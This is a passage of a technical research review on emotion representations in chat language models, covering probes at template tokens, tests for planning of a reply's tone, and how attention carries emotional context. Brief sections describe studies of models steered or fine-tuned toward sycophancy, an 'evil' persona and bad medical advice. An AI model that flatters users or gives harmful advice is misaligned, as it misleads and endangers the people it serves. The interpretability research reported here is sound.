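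A researcher could instead build separate directions for the user's emotion and the assistant's. This requires conversations in which every user emotion occurs equally often with every reply emotion, which makes 36 combinations for six emotions. Averaging the vectors from all the conversations with a sad user and subtracting the overall average gives a direction for a sad user, because the tones of the replies cancel out. Doing the same for all the sad replies gives a direction for a sad assistant. If the two directions are nearly the same at the pre-reply token, this method cannot detect whose sadness is represented there. If they differ, the scores on both would show which of the two tones the position holds.

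The ratings that Martorell and Bianchi collected suggest that models do not sharply separate the user's emotional state from the assistant's. They asked each model how happy it was, how happy the assistant seemed and how happy the user seemed, and repeated the questions for three other states. The model's rating of itself was associated almost as strongly with its rating of the user (0.27 to 0.38) as with its rating of the assistant (0.31 to 0.44). For focus, the association with the user rating was stronger. Larger Llama and Gemma models separated the user from the assistant better than smaller ones did.

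A friendly user and a friendly assistant often share a mood, though, so some association between the ratings is reasonable. The ratings are also outputs, and a model may represent a difference that it doesn't use when asked for a rating.

### Does chat training make a difference?

Base models are trained on plenty of dialogue, but not to answer as an assistant. If the user's tone appeared at the turn boundary in both the base and chat versions of a model, but the reply's tone appeared there only in the chat version, the reply's tone would probably come from chat training.

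Such a comparison makes sense only if an emotion direction means much the same in the base and chat versions of a model, as seems to be the case in Google's Gemma 2. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, computed the 171 emotion directions in both versions at three sizes. At every size, chat training slightly strengthened the correlation between the main axis and valence, by 0.05 to 0.06. It weakened the correlation between the second axis and arousal by 0.02 to 0.14. All of these changes were below the 0.15 threshold he had set in advance.

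He averaged over many tokens of plain stories, without a chat template, so these results do not show what happens at the turn boundary. Zhang and Zhong's results do not show this either, because they report only one figure for each base model. The missing test is to give the base and chat models the same templated prompt and fit probes for the user's tone and the reply's tone at the last token in each model.

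### What can go wrong in the comparison

This test compares two correlations, and both are very uncertain when the set of prompts is small. Hollowell's earlier test at the last token of the user's turn used 12 scenarios. With 12 prompts, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.87. With 200 prompts, the interval is 0.50 to 0.68.

The two correlations are not independent either, since both use the same prompts and the same ratings of the replies. Hollowell had this problem when he compared base and chat models against the same human ratings. His threshold of 0.15 ignored the overlap, which made it six to fifteen times stricter. A better method is to draw random samples of the prompts, with repeats, recompute both correlations on each sample, and measure how much the difference between them varies.

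Having 171 emotion scores per prompt does not make up for having few prompts, because the scores are not independent. The scores for "angry" and "furious" rise and fall together, and in Gemma 2 a single axis accounts for 27 to 32 percent of the variance among all the directions.

A high correlation between the 171 scores at one position and the 171 at the other is also not reliable evidence that the positions hold the same emotions. In a check that shows this problem, Hollowell applied one set of directions to base and chat models on 500 neutral dialogues and correlated the two lists of average scores. He then repeated this after subtracting each model's average vector.

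| Model size | Correlation before subtracting | Correlation after subtracting |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.997 | 0.833 |
| 9B | 0.999 | −0.121 |
| 27B | 0.999 | 0.954 |

In the 9B model, the near-perfect agreement came entirely from the constant part of the vectors. The vectors at two template tokens could agree for the same reason, so correcting for constant offsets matters here too.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) measures one emotion direction in the user's message, the whole reply and each token of the reply, and notes that scores from a whole message and from a single token are not directly comparable. This design would suit the question well, but the sentence that should report the single-token result still contains a placeholder.

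Differences between chat templates limit which positions researchers can compare. The boundaries in Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 match closely enough for Gilg and colleagues to line up their three positions. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the closing instruction mark is both the end of the user's turn and the pre-reply token, so researchers can compare it only with the user's last word or punctuation mark.

Gemma 3's template has no separate system section, so Gilg and colleagues put their instructions about tone at the start of the user's message. Other templates have a system section before the first user turn. In both cases, the instruction comes before the end of the user's message, so the vectors there can already reflect the requested tone, which makes it harder to distinguish the user's tone from the reply's. Putting the instruction last avoids this, because the vectors before it cannot reflect it.

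## Is the tone of the reply planned before it is written?

The evidence so far shows that the emotional tone of a reply is often predictable from the prompt, but not that models plan it. Probes can predict several properties of a reply before the model starts writing, such as its length or which animal a story will introduce. But a prediction can be accurate even if the model has no plan. For example, anyone who reads "My dog died this morning" can predict a gentle reply without looking inside a model.

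### A plan, or the facts behind it

After the generator message, the vector at the pre-reply token might encode that the household is in danger, which is a fact about the prompt. It might also encode that the reply will sound alarmed, which is a plan if it makes the later words alarmed. A probe for alarm would succeed in both cases. Even without a plan, the model could write an alarmed reply, because each new token can draw on "generator" and "basement" again.

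*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular word or concept later than the next token (forward planning). The same representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word or concept (backward planning). Predictability alone is not enough, because a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is predictable far in advance without needing a plan.

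Backward planning is hard to recognise in tone, because a sympathetic reply is usually sympathetic from start to finish. A more informative example would be a reply that changes tone, such as "I'm glad you're all warm, but please turn the generator off and get everyone outside." A representation of the coming warning would meet both conditions if it caused the model to begin with reassurance. If the model began to represent the warning only at "but", the reassurance was just a response to the message's friendly tone.

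The two explanations predict different results in these tests:

| Test | If the state holds only facts about the prompt | If the state is a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the tone from the text, using a separate model | About as accurate as a probe on the state | Less accurate, at least where the model answers unusually |
| Sample many replies to one prompt | The tone may depend on how each reply happens to open | The tone is similar even when the openings differ |
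| Fix the opening words and predict a late sentence | The state adds nothing to the text | The state still adds something |

### Why would a model prepare for later words?

Language models are trained to predict the next token, so it is not obvious why they would prepare for anything further ahead. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one token that doesn't help predict the next token but is useful later. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same computation happens to help with later tokens too.

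To separate them, Wu and colleagues split the training signal into parts. If $\theta_i$ is the copy of the model's weights at work at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ is the average error of the prediction at position $j$, the signal is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i}\ \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at the position itself. The terms with $j > i$ change what the model computes at position $i$ to help later predictions, and only these encourage pre-caching. The paper calls training without them myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier tokens, but training never adjusts an earlier vector to help a later prediction.

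The first test was an artificial task where pre-caching should help. The model receives a random number at each position. Usually it just repeats that number, but with probability $p$ it must add the sines of multiples of the previous ten numbers. A small model can do this easily by computing and storing one sine per position, but it struggles to compute all ten at once. With $p = 0.01$, there is a 90 percent chance that a stored sine will never be needed. The ordinary model still learned to store them and had an error of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

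The results for natural language were very different. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on passages of 64 tokens:

| Version of GPT-2 | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No information from earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens reduces the error by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training. About 94 percent of the benefit therefore remains without pre-caching, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. In Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, myopic training worsened predictions more as model size increased, so pre-caching may matter more in today's much larger models. Passages of 64 tokens are also too short to show whether a model prepares for the end of a long reply.

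Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, added a third explanation, circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature is useful at some positions, the model may also compute it where it isn't. They traced how a small model trained on the board game Othello learned to represent squares that had no bearing on the next legal move. On their scale of influence, circuit sharing (95 percent interval 2.93 to 9.91) contributed more than pre-caching (0.55 to 3.05).

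Any of these mechanisms could put the reply's tone into the vector at the pre-reply token. The first word may depend on the tone ("Congratulations" or "Sorry"), later words depend on it too, and the model has to track tone throughout the reply with the same weights. Finding the tone at that token is therefore not evidence of pre-caching. Breadcrumbs wouldn't rule out a plan as Hanna and Ameisen define it either, because information the model computes for the first word could still control the rest of the reply.

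### Predicting a whole reply from the prompt

The broadest claim about planning comes from Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They trained small neural networks on a model's prompt vectors to predict six properties of its reply:

- its length
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
- the animal that a story introduces
- the answer to a multiple-choice question, given after an explanation
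- whether the answer to a hard question will be correct
- whether the model will take the right side on a factual claim

The researchers tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base versions. The probes beat chance on all the classification tasks, and their predictions of length and number of steps correlated with the true values. The probes also worked, less accurately, on a second dataset for each task. Within a model family, predictions were better for larger models.

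Dong and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that models plan part of their reply as soon as they have read the prompt. But a probe could beat chance by using information in the prompt, without detecting a plan. For example, one multiple-choice question asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, and one option is "populated areas". A probe could predict the model's answer by detecting which option is right. Similarly, it could predict the number of steps in a maths solution from the problem's difficulty, since harder problems usually need more steps. The probes also predicted reply length far better than the models did when asked for an estimate, but this may only mean that the models are bad at estimating.

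Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added a causal test. They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence with a new animal. In Llama 3 8B, a probe at the last prompt token predicted which of four common animals would appear. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. For the causal test, they replaced all the vectors the model had computed at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10 percent of cases, and the original animal usually stayed.

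If the model had stored a plan for the animal only at the last token, the new animal should have appeared. This does not rule out planning altogether, because a plan spread over several tokens could survive the swap. But the sentences showed no other sign of a plan. For example, one continuation introduced "a small, curious fox", and the same words would have fitted many other animals. Of the six properties, only this one was tested causally.

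Tone is closer to personality than to a choice of animal. Gilg and colleagues, citing Chen and colleagues, report that persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as evil and sycophancy, predict and steer a model's behaviour. However, a trait score taken before the reply may only reflect an instruction in the prompt. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), a language model wrote five system prompts at each of five levels of each trait. The persona scores were linearly related to the level, though only weakly for hallucination. This test compares the score with the prompt rather than the reply, and anyone who reads a prompt demanding extreme flattery can predict flattery. A harder test would keep the instruction fixed and see whether the score predicts which user messages get the most flattering replies.

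### How much can the text predict without the model?

A text-only baseline learns from the same labels as the probe but has no access to the activations of the model under study. It sometimes predicts the labels very well. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a direction in a model's activations to measure how far its replies were from its default assistant character. Long conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, for instance, moved three chat models away from that character. The researchers then converted each of 15,000 user messages into a vector with a separate text encoder of only 0.6 billion parameters, and used these vectors to predict the next reply's position along this direction.

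The small encoder, which was given only the latest message, produced vectors that explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance, equivalent to correlations of about 0.73 to 0.88. A correlation of 0.8 from a probe on the model's own prompt vectors would therefore not be good evidence by itself that the reply's tone was set in advance.

No baseline can show that the text lacks the information, because the model computes its vectors only from the text. A predictor that ran an exact copy of the model would match any probe. Beating a text encoder shows only that the model has computed something that is hard to extract from the encoder's vectors. The encoder should therefore be as capable as possible, and another chat model of similar size would be a good choice. If its vectors predict the first model's tone equally well, the probe is probably detecting facts that any capable reader would notice.

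The comparison by Gilg and colleagues shows both what such a baseline can do and where it falls short. They paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless tasks on the same topics and supplied a reply that carried out each one. At the end of that reply, they scored the conversation with their preference probe on Gemma-3-27B. They also trained a probe for the same preferences on vectors from a text encoder with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average score for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones:

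| Scored by | Default assistant | Evil character | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's vectors | −4.52 | +1.15 | +5.67 |
| Probe on the text encoder's vectors | −3.23 | −1.01 | +2.22 |

The encoder received the same conversations, including the instruction to play an evil character, but unlike the model's probe, it still rated harmful tasks lower. Some instructions did affect the encoder, since its ratings of true and false statements reversed when the prompt included an instruction to lie. A control prompt with a different character did not reverse Gemma's ratings, so playing a character was not enough to cause the reversal.

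This is good evidence that Gemma's vectors contain something about the character's preferences that the encoder misses. It is not conclusive, because the encoder's gap also shrank, and a better encoder's gap might have reversed too. Gilg and colleagues point out that their tests do not hold every descriptive feature of the context fixed.

However, the result is not evidence of planning, because it was measured after the reply was complete, and a plan would have to be present before the reply begins.

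Another of their results does come from before the reply. The probe they fitted to the default assistant's preferences predicted the evil character's choices with a correlation of 0.243, even though the two characters' preferences correlated at −0.146, so it was not just predicting what the assistant would choose. But the character's instructions were in the prompt, so this result also needs a text-only baseline before it can count as evidence of a plan.

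### Several replies to one prompt

Dong and colleagues had the models always pick the most probable next token, so each prompt had one reply. For ordinary use, where a model samples its tokens, they suggest averaging a property of the reply over about ten replies, or training the probe to predict how the property is distributed.

Averaging raises the highest score that a probe can reach. Let $B$ be the variance in average tone between prompts, and $W$ the variance in tone among replies to a single prompt. If a probe is scored against the average of $m$ replies, its highest possible correlation is

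$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{B}{B + W/m}}$$

If tone varies as much among replies to the same prompt as average tone varies between prompts, even a perfect probe's predictions cannot correlate above 0.71 with tone measured from one reply per prompt. Averaging the tone of ten replies per prompt raises this limit to 0.95. A low correlation with single replies may therefore come from random sampling, not from a lack of information at the pre-reply token.

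Repeated sampling can also show when the tone is set. Suppose the model answers the generator message 20 times, and ten replies open with "Lovely to hear!" and stay cheerful while the other ten open with "Please stop" and sound alarmed. The vector at the pre-reply token was the same every time, so it can't explain the difference in tone, which probably came from the random choice of opening word. If all 20 replies had ended with an urgent warning whatever their opening, the cause could have been a plan or just the danger described in the message.

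### Predicting what comes after the opening

A probe at the pre-reply token may predict the tone of a whole reply only by detecting the first word, which the model chooses using the vector at that token. A reply that opens with "Congratulations", for example, is likely to stay cheerful. To remove this shortcut, a researcher could supply the same neutral opening after every prompt, let the model continue, and try to predict the tone of the fourth sentence from the vector at the pre-reply token. The probe would also have to beat a text-only baseline, because the model can still use the facts in the prompt to set the tone when it writes the fourth sentence. The opening should be one the model might have written itself, since an unnatural one could disrupt an existing plan.

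Probing for the properties that Dong and colleagues chose gives partial evidence of planning, because the first token of the reply does not determine them. When they also applied their probes during the reply, accuracy in predicting the animal was high at first, fell in the middle and rose again shortly before the animal appeared. They interpret this as a rough plan, followed by word-by-word writing and then a clearer plan.

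This pattern has a simpler explanation. The probes were trained on prompt vectors, and a probe can fail at a different position even if the information is still there, as happens with emotion directions at template tokens. We would expect the rise near the end in any model that is about to write the animal's name.

### Where the evidence for planning is stronger

The best-supported claims concern single words. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3 models continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article depends on the noun that follows. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features that represent "accountant" were already active before the article. Switching off such features made the model less likely to write "an" where it was correct, and strengthening them helped in cases where it would otherwise have got "an" wrong. This meets both of their conditions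 for planning, but only for a word immediately after the article.

Rhyming couplets require a longer plan, and the line break after the first line is comparable to the turn boundary before a reply. Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which represented a rhyming word such as "rabbit" in advance and wrote a line that led up to it. Results for open models are mixed:

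- In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes predicted the coming rhyme better at the line break than at the first token of the new line. The advantage grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter version.
- In *What's the plan?* (2026), steering at the line break could change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B.
- Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found that Gemma 2 2B improvised on the poem task where Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned.
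- Hanna and Ameisen could push the larger Qwen3 models towards a new rhyme, with about 40 percent accuracy, but the words before the rhyme did not prepare for it.

The probing result has the same weakness as the others, because the last word of the first line already determines which sounds will rhyme.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) provides the most useful warning for research on tone. Its interventions at the line break almost completely determined the next token, but the effect disappeared within the line and did not change the rhyme in any of the seven test settings (8,640 lines in total). An intervention at the turn boundary could likewise change a reply's first word without affecting its later tone. The paper acknowledges that much larger models may plan, or that its tools may have missed the plan.

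Tone also needs less planning than rhyme. A poet who ignores the rhyme until the last word may find that no word fits, but a model can write a comforting reply one word at a time as long as it can draw on the user's message. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models may learn to plan only after they run out of simpler ways to reduce their errors. If so, the best place to look for a plan is a reply whose opening has to prepare for a change of tone, such as one that reassures the user before giving bad news.

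## How does emotional context reach later tokens?

Each token of a reply gets its emotional context from earlier positions through attention. Those positions include the user's words, the turn boundary and what the model has already written. It is still unclear how much each contributes to the reply's tone. Zhang and Zhong could detect the user's emotion hundreds of tokens into a reply, but the reply's own wording may explain that.

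### Attention as a weighted sum

A new token's vector starts as only its embedding. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) points out that only attention moves information between positions, so any emotional context from earlier tokens must reach the new token that way.

Each attention head computes a key and a value from the vector at every earlier token, and a query from the vector at the new one. The match between the query and a key sets the weight of that earlier token, and the value is what the token contributes. In a form equivalent to the one given by Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, the head's output is

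$$\mathbf{o} = \sum_j \alpha_j \mathbf{v}_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $\mathbf{q}$ is the query, $\mathbf{k}_j$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ are the key and value of token $j$, and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The weights $\alpha_j$ are positive and add up to 1.

Suppose one number in each value measures tone. A head puts a weight of 0.6 on the pre-reply token, which has a tone of 1, and 0.1 on a user word with a tone of −2. The other 0.3 falls on tokens with no tone. The new token then receives

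$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-2) + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$$

The result is mildly pleasant, although the user's word was strongly unpleasant. Another head with weights of 0.2 and 0.5 on the same two tokens would contribute 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. A layer has many heads that can weight the same tokens differently, so later tokens do not all receive one fixed tone from the prompt.

Once the model has computed a token's keys and values, they stay fixed. They are stored in the KV cache and reused for every new token. Nothing in the reply can change what the model stored at "furious", but each new token can give it a different weight. The method in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) relies on this reuse. It edits the stored keys and values once, after the model has processed the prompt, and the edit continues to affect the tokens that follow.

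Emotion may influence the attention weights as well as the values. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026), a classifier identified the emotion of a passage with 86 percent accuracy from features of the model's attention pattern. Excited passages spread attention most widely, while sad and surprised ones concentrated it near a few salient tokens. Some of this could come from the form of the texts, since texts that express different emotions also differ in length. In Zhang and Zhong's collection, the median surprised message has 12 words and the median sad one has 27.

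### Three routes into the reply

Suppose the model is partway through answering the generator message and has written "Please turn it off". The urgency of the next words could come from three places:

- the user's words, such as "generator" and "basement"
- a position where the model has already combined those words, such as the exclamation mark or the pre-reply token
- the reply's own words, because a sentence that starts urgently usually continues that way

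*From Encoding to Generation* recorded where attention went while Llama 3.2 3B wrote 200 short replies to emotional messages. The shares are averages over all layers and heads:

| Tokens that received the attention | Share |
|---|---|
| Template tokens, including the system instructions | 44.7% |
| The marker at the very start of the text | 34.8% |
| Earlier tokens of the reply | 14.7% |
| The user's message | 5.8% |

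Most of this attention cannot have carried the user's emotion. The marker at the start has nothing before it, so its vector is the same in every conversation. The system instructions also come before the user's message, so they cannot encode its emotion either. Of the template tokens, only the turn boundary could have carried it, and the paper does not report that token's share of attention separately. The reply's own words received about two and a half times as much attention as the user's message.

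The study counted a token in the user's message as emotion-related if its vector at layer 11 had a cosine similarity of at least 0.10 with the direction for the message's emotion. These tokens received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the others in the message, mostly in layers 10 to 15. They could include a comma whose vector carries the emotion of a clause, as well as words like "furious", so the result is not clear evidence that later tokens get emotional context directly from emotional words.

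The amount of attention a token receives is also a poor guide to how much that token affects the output. In the numerical example, the user's word had a sixth of the pre-reply token's weight but a third of its influence on tone. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five interventions and found a similar mismatch in behaviour. The intervention that received the most attention had no effect, while the only effective one received less.

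### What blocking a route would show

Researchers can test whether a route between two positions matters by blocking it. This method, called attention knockout, sets the attention score between the positions to minus infinity before the weights are calculated, which makes the attention weight between them zero. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations* used it on factual statements and found that information about the relation reached the last token in earlier layers than information about the subject did.

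For the tone of a reply, the tests would be as follows:

| Attention to block while the model writes | Result if the tone depends mainly on this route |
|---|---|
| From the reply to the user's emotional words | The reply loses its tone, although the turn boundary is still available |
| From the reply to punctuation and the turn boundary | The reply loses its tone, although the emotional words are still available |
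| From each reply token to earlier reply tokens | The opening keeps its tone, but later sentences lose it |

The third test would also ruin the grammar, because the model needs its earlier words to finish a sentence. A less disruptive version is to supply an emotionally flat opening and see whether the rest of the reply stays flat. The first two tests each block only one route, which will change little if the other route is enough by itself, so a researcher also has to block both together.

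Blocking a token also moves its attention weight to the remaining tokens, as *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) notes. If we block the pre-reply token in the numerical example, the weights of 0.1 and 0.3 grow to 0.25 and 0.75, and the head's contribution becomes −0.5 instead of the −0.2 we would get by just subtracting that token's contribution. The reply could become gloomier because the user's word now has more weight, rather than because the pre-reply token had been making the reply more cheerful.

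These experiments therefore need controls. *Cultural Binding Heads* also blocks the connection to an identity unrelated to the item in question. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which traces how a model chooses between named options, blocks each kind of connection in four consecutive layers at a time and compares the result with blocking other kinds in the same layers. For emotion, a suitable control would block an equal number of neutral words that receive about as much attention as the emotional ones.

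The best evidence from blocking experiments that a token can summarize earlier text comes from prompts with solved examples. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) prevented the label after each example from drawing on the example's text. This changed the model's answers more than isolating random other words did, and the effect was largest when the block covered the first five layers. The labels therefore seem to gather information in the early layers that the model later uses to answer.

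None of these studies blocked the routes by which emotional context could affect a reply's tone. The comma-patching experiment by Tigges and colleagues comes closest, though it tested plain sentiment. It froze the attention pattern, which avoids the problem of shifting attention weights, but the model was completing a sentence rather than writing a reply.

### Swapping what the model has stored

Researchers can also replace the stored keys and values without changing attention. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) did this with three chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained versions of each model to show 12 different behaviours, such as always answering in German or giving bad medical advice. They then had the original model answer using keys and values that the trained version had computed.

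Many of the behaviours transferred to the original models, which generally answered in German although their weights had not changed. The original Qwen2.5-7B's rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 4.8 percent when it used the medically trained model's keys and values for both the prompt and the reply. The trained model's own rate was 7.2 percent. Skills such as extracting data records mostly did not transfer.

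Loos and Eberle also extended the swap one token at a time. Swapping the user's message usually had little effect, but swapping the template tokens between the message and the answer made a difference, especially the last token. For learned dispositions such as bad advice and sycophancy, that single token had a large effect. So these template tokens can carry a general manner of answering into the reply.

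A user's emotion might reach later tokens differently. Loos and Eberle point out that the influential positions held the same tokens in every training example, which may be why training changed the model's processing there. The emotion of a message depends on its words, so the positions of those words could matter much more.

The token-by-token result is also weak evidence about the effect of the reply's own words. Swapping the stored vectors of the answer tokens mostly had no further effect, but the researchers supplied the whole answer in this test, so its words were the same at every stage of the swap. The result suggests that those vectors held little of the trained behaviour beyond what the words already conveyed, though the words themselves could still have had a large effect.

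*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) gives clearer evidence that a model can use information stored at tokens with no meaning. The model was asked to add two numbers in a prompt that also contained a row of filler dots. When the researchers replaced the keys and values at the dots with those from a different problem, the other problem's answer rose from about 88th to 18th place in the model's ranking. Twelve of the positions accounted for 93 percent of the change. The swap usually disrupted the correct answer without moving the other answer into first place, and an intermediate sum is more precise than a mood. Still, there is no obvious reason why a model couldn't use information about tone stored at a line break in the same way.

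Zhu and Zhu changed the model's vector only at the final prompt token. This often preserved much of the effect of changing the vector at every token, and it could even affect the format of an answer that came after reasoning. The altered position stayed available to later tokens throughout the reply, but the change also affected the first words of the reply, which influenced the words after them. To separate these two effects, a researcher would have to keep the reply's wording the same with and without the change.

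### Which heads and neurons are involved?

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* looked for the individual components that produce an emotional reply in Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers used the prompts that asked for six different emotions to compute a direction for each emotion at the last input token in every layer. They ranked the MLP neurons by how much each added along that direction. They also switched off one attention head at a time and measured how far the score along the direction fell.

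A few neurons and attention heads in each layer had most of the effect on the emotion score. Removing the top two to four neurons per layer lowered the score sharply, and removing up to 128 lowered it only a little more. The researchers found the same pattern when they removed up to eight attention heads per layer. Removing random neurons or heads barely changed the score.

For neurons, this is partly true by construction. The researchers chose the neurons that add most along the emotion direction, so removing them has to reduce the score, and random neurons add little to it. The score measures the vector at the last input token, not the tone of the reply.

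The better evidence comes from the replies. For each emotion, the researchers assembled a circuit averaging ten components per attention or MLP block. They then removed the emotion instruction and added the activity typical of the target emotion to those components. A judge model rated 99.65 percent of the replies as having the right emotional style. The paper says that this intervention changes "only the last token". If that means the last token of the prompt, attention or the reply's own words must have carried the emotion to later tokens. If the researchers also changed each new token as it became the last one, the experiment shows nothing about how emotion reaches later tokens.

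The circuits for different emotions had an average overlap of 0.454 in their heads but only 0.056 in their neurons. The paper concludes that emotions share attention pathways but have their own neurons. However, Llama 3.2 3B has only 24 heads per layer, compared with 8,192 neurons. Two random sets of ten heads out of 24 would share about four, which is 42 percent of each set, or 26 percent of the heads in the two sets combined. Two random sets of ten neurons would almost never share any. The overlap in heads may therefore be largely chance, while the overlap in neurons is more surprising.

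The emotion in this study also came from an instruction such as "Always reply in anger." The attention heads it found carry a requested emotion to the end of the prompt, but they may or may not carry a user's own distress there.

### How long does the user's tone last?

The main evidence on how long emotional context lasts comes from Zhang and Zhong, who had Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B write replies of up to 512 tokens. Their probe predicted the emotion of the user's message from the vector at one token of the reply and a learned code for that token's position in the reply. They trained the probe at random positions and tested it at positions from 0 to 400.

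The user's emotion remained detectable for hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly. Disgust faded faster than anger, even though the models represent the two similarly. Zhang and Zhong suggest that an assistant keeps up a calming or sympathetic tone with an upset user, but with a happy user it returns to neutral after a short "I am glad to hear that!"

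This explanation doesn't need any lasting internal trace of the user's message. If the reply is still soothing the user at token 300, the probe can predict from the reply alone that the user was upset. The topic could also help, since people get angry and frightened about different things and the reply stays on topic. Zhang and Zhong did not test how well someone could guess the emotion from the reply's text.

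The differences between emotions are also uncertain because a probe outputs a label even when it can no longer detect the emotion. If it defaults to "anger", it will label every angry message correctly, and anger will seem to persist however long the reply is. To rule this out, we would need to know how often the probe mislabels other messages as angry late in the reply. The late results also come only from longer replies, because shorter ones have no tokens at those positions.

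*From Encoding to Generation* found what looks like the opposite pattern. It processed the user's message and the finished reply as plain text and measured how closely each matched the direction for the user's emotion. The average cosine similarity fell from 0.239 in the message to 0.125 in the reply. It fell most for "furious" (by 0.269) and "angry" (by 0.229), and barely fell for "hopeful" (by 0.017). For "grateful", it rose slightly.

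So anger lasts longest when measured with a trained probe and drops most when measured along a direction for anger, and both results can be right. A calm apology doesn't resemble angry writing, so it scores low on the anger direction. But people mostly apologise to someone who is upset, so a trained probe can still identify an angry user from the apology.

A researcher could isolate the prompt's effect by putting the same reply after two different messages. For example, one user writes "My router has died AGAIN, I'm so sick of this", another writes "My router has died, no rush!", and both get the same instructions for restarting it. If a probe can still distinguish the users at the 200th token of the instructions, the difference must come from their messages, because the instructions are identical.

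### Does a tone persist over several turns?

Zhang and Zhong's prompts each contained only one message. In longer conversations, the latest message seems to matter most. When Martorell and Bianchi replaced only the last user message, their mood readings just before the reply had little in common with the original ones.

Lu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the assistant's character. The latest user message accurately predicted the next reply's position relative to the default assistant, but it explained only 10 percent of the variance in the change in position from the previous reply. They infer that the position depends more on the latest message than on the previous position.

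The 10 percent figure is hard to interpret. If the model's position depended only on the latest message, and successive messages were unrelated, the latest message would explain about a third of the variance in the change. The rest would come from the previous message and from noise in both replies. A lower figure could mean that successive messages resemble each other, as they do in any real conversation, or that something carries over from earlier turns. Keeping the latest message fixed while varying the turns before it would distinguish between these explanations.

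Tone can also drift over a conversation, and the direction varies by model. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) scored the messages of six models for emotion. Between early and late turns, the average score for "neutral" fell from 0.570 to 0.457 in Claude Haiku but rose from 0.713 to 0.864 in Nemotron. Four of the six models became less neutral. These scores come from the text, so they do not show whether the models carried an internal state from turn to turn or just continued in the style of the earlier messages.

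### Recalled at each step, or active throughout?

A model can have access to the user's fear at every token without representing it at every token. While it writes "Carbon monoxide has no smell", the vectors may contain no trace of alarm. Two sentences later, an attention head can attend to "basement" again and retrieve the alarm from there. A continuously active state would instead be present in the vectors at every token, even at words where it makes no difference.

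The architecture limits how emotional context could persist across tokens. An attention head in one layer can draw only on the vectors that earlier tokens had on entering that layer, and its output goes into the next layer up. Information therefore moves up a layer each time it passes from one token to another. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers, so if each token got the emotional tone only from the token directly before it, the tone could travel no more than 28 tokens. A tone that lasts for hundreds of tokens must come from attention to distant positions or from the words of the reply.

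Some newer models store context differently. In Qwen3.5-4B, one of the models Loos and Eberle tested, 24 of the 32 attention layers keep a running state of fixed size instead of separate keys and values for every token. These layers update their state at each new token, so a tone could remain in the state throughout a reply without appearing in the vector at every token.

If a probe detects the emotional state at every token of a reply, the state may be continuously active, or the model may be retrieving the tone again at each token. The probe's readings would look the same in both cases.

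A failed probe also doesn't show that there is no such state. The probe may be looking along the wrong direction, at the wrong layer, or for a simple pattern when the model uses a complicated one. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises the more basic possibility that emotion directions capture only the part of a model's representation of a situation that happens to match human emotions. After the generator message, a model could keep representing "these people are in danger and don't know it" throughout its reply. That state might shape every sentence and still score close to zero on fear, since nobody in the house is afraid.

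Asking a model about the emotional context of a prompt cannot replace using a probe. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tested whether models keep to a constraint over dialogues of up to 50 turns, and found that they could often state the constraint correctly just before breaking it. A model might likewise report that the user is grieving and then answer with a cheerful list of tips.

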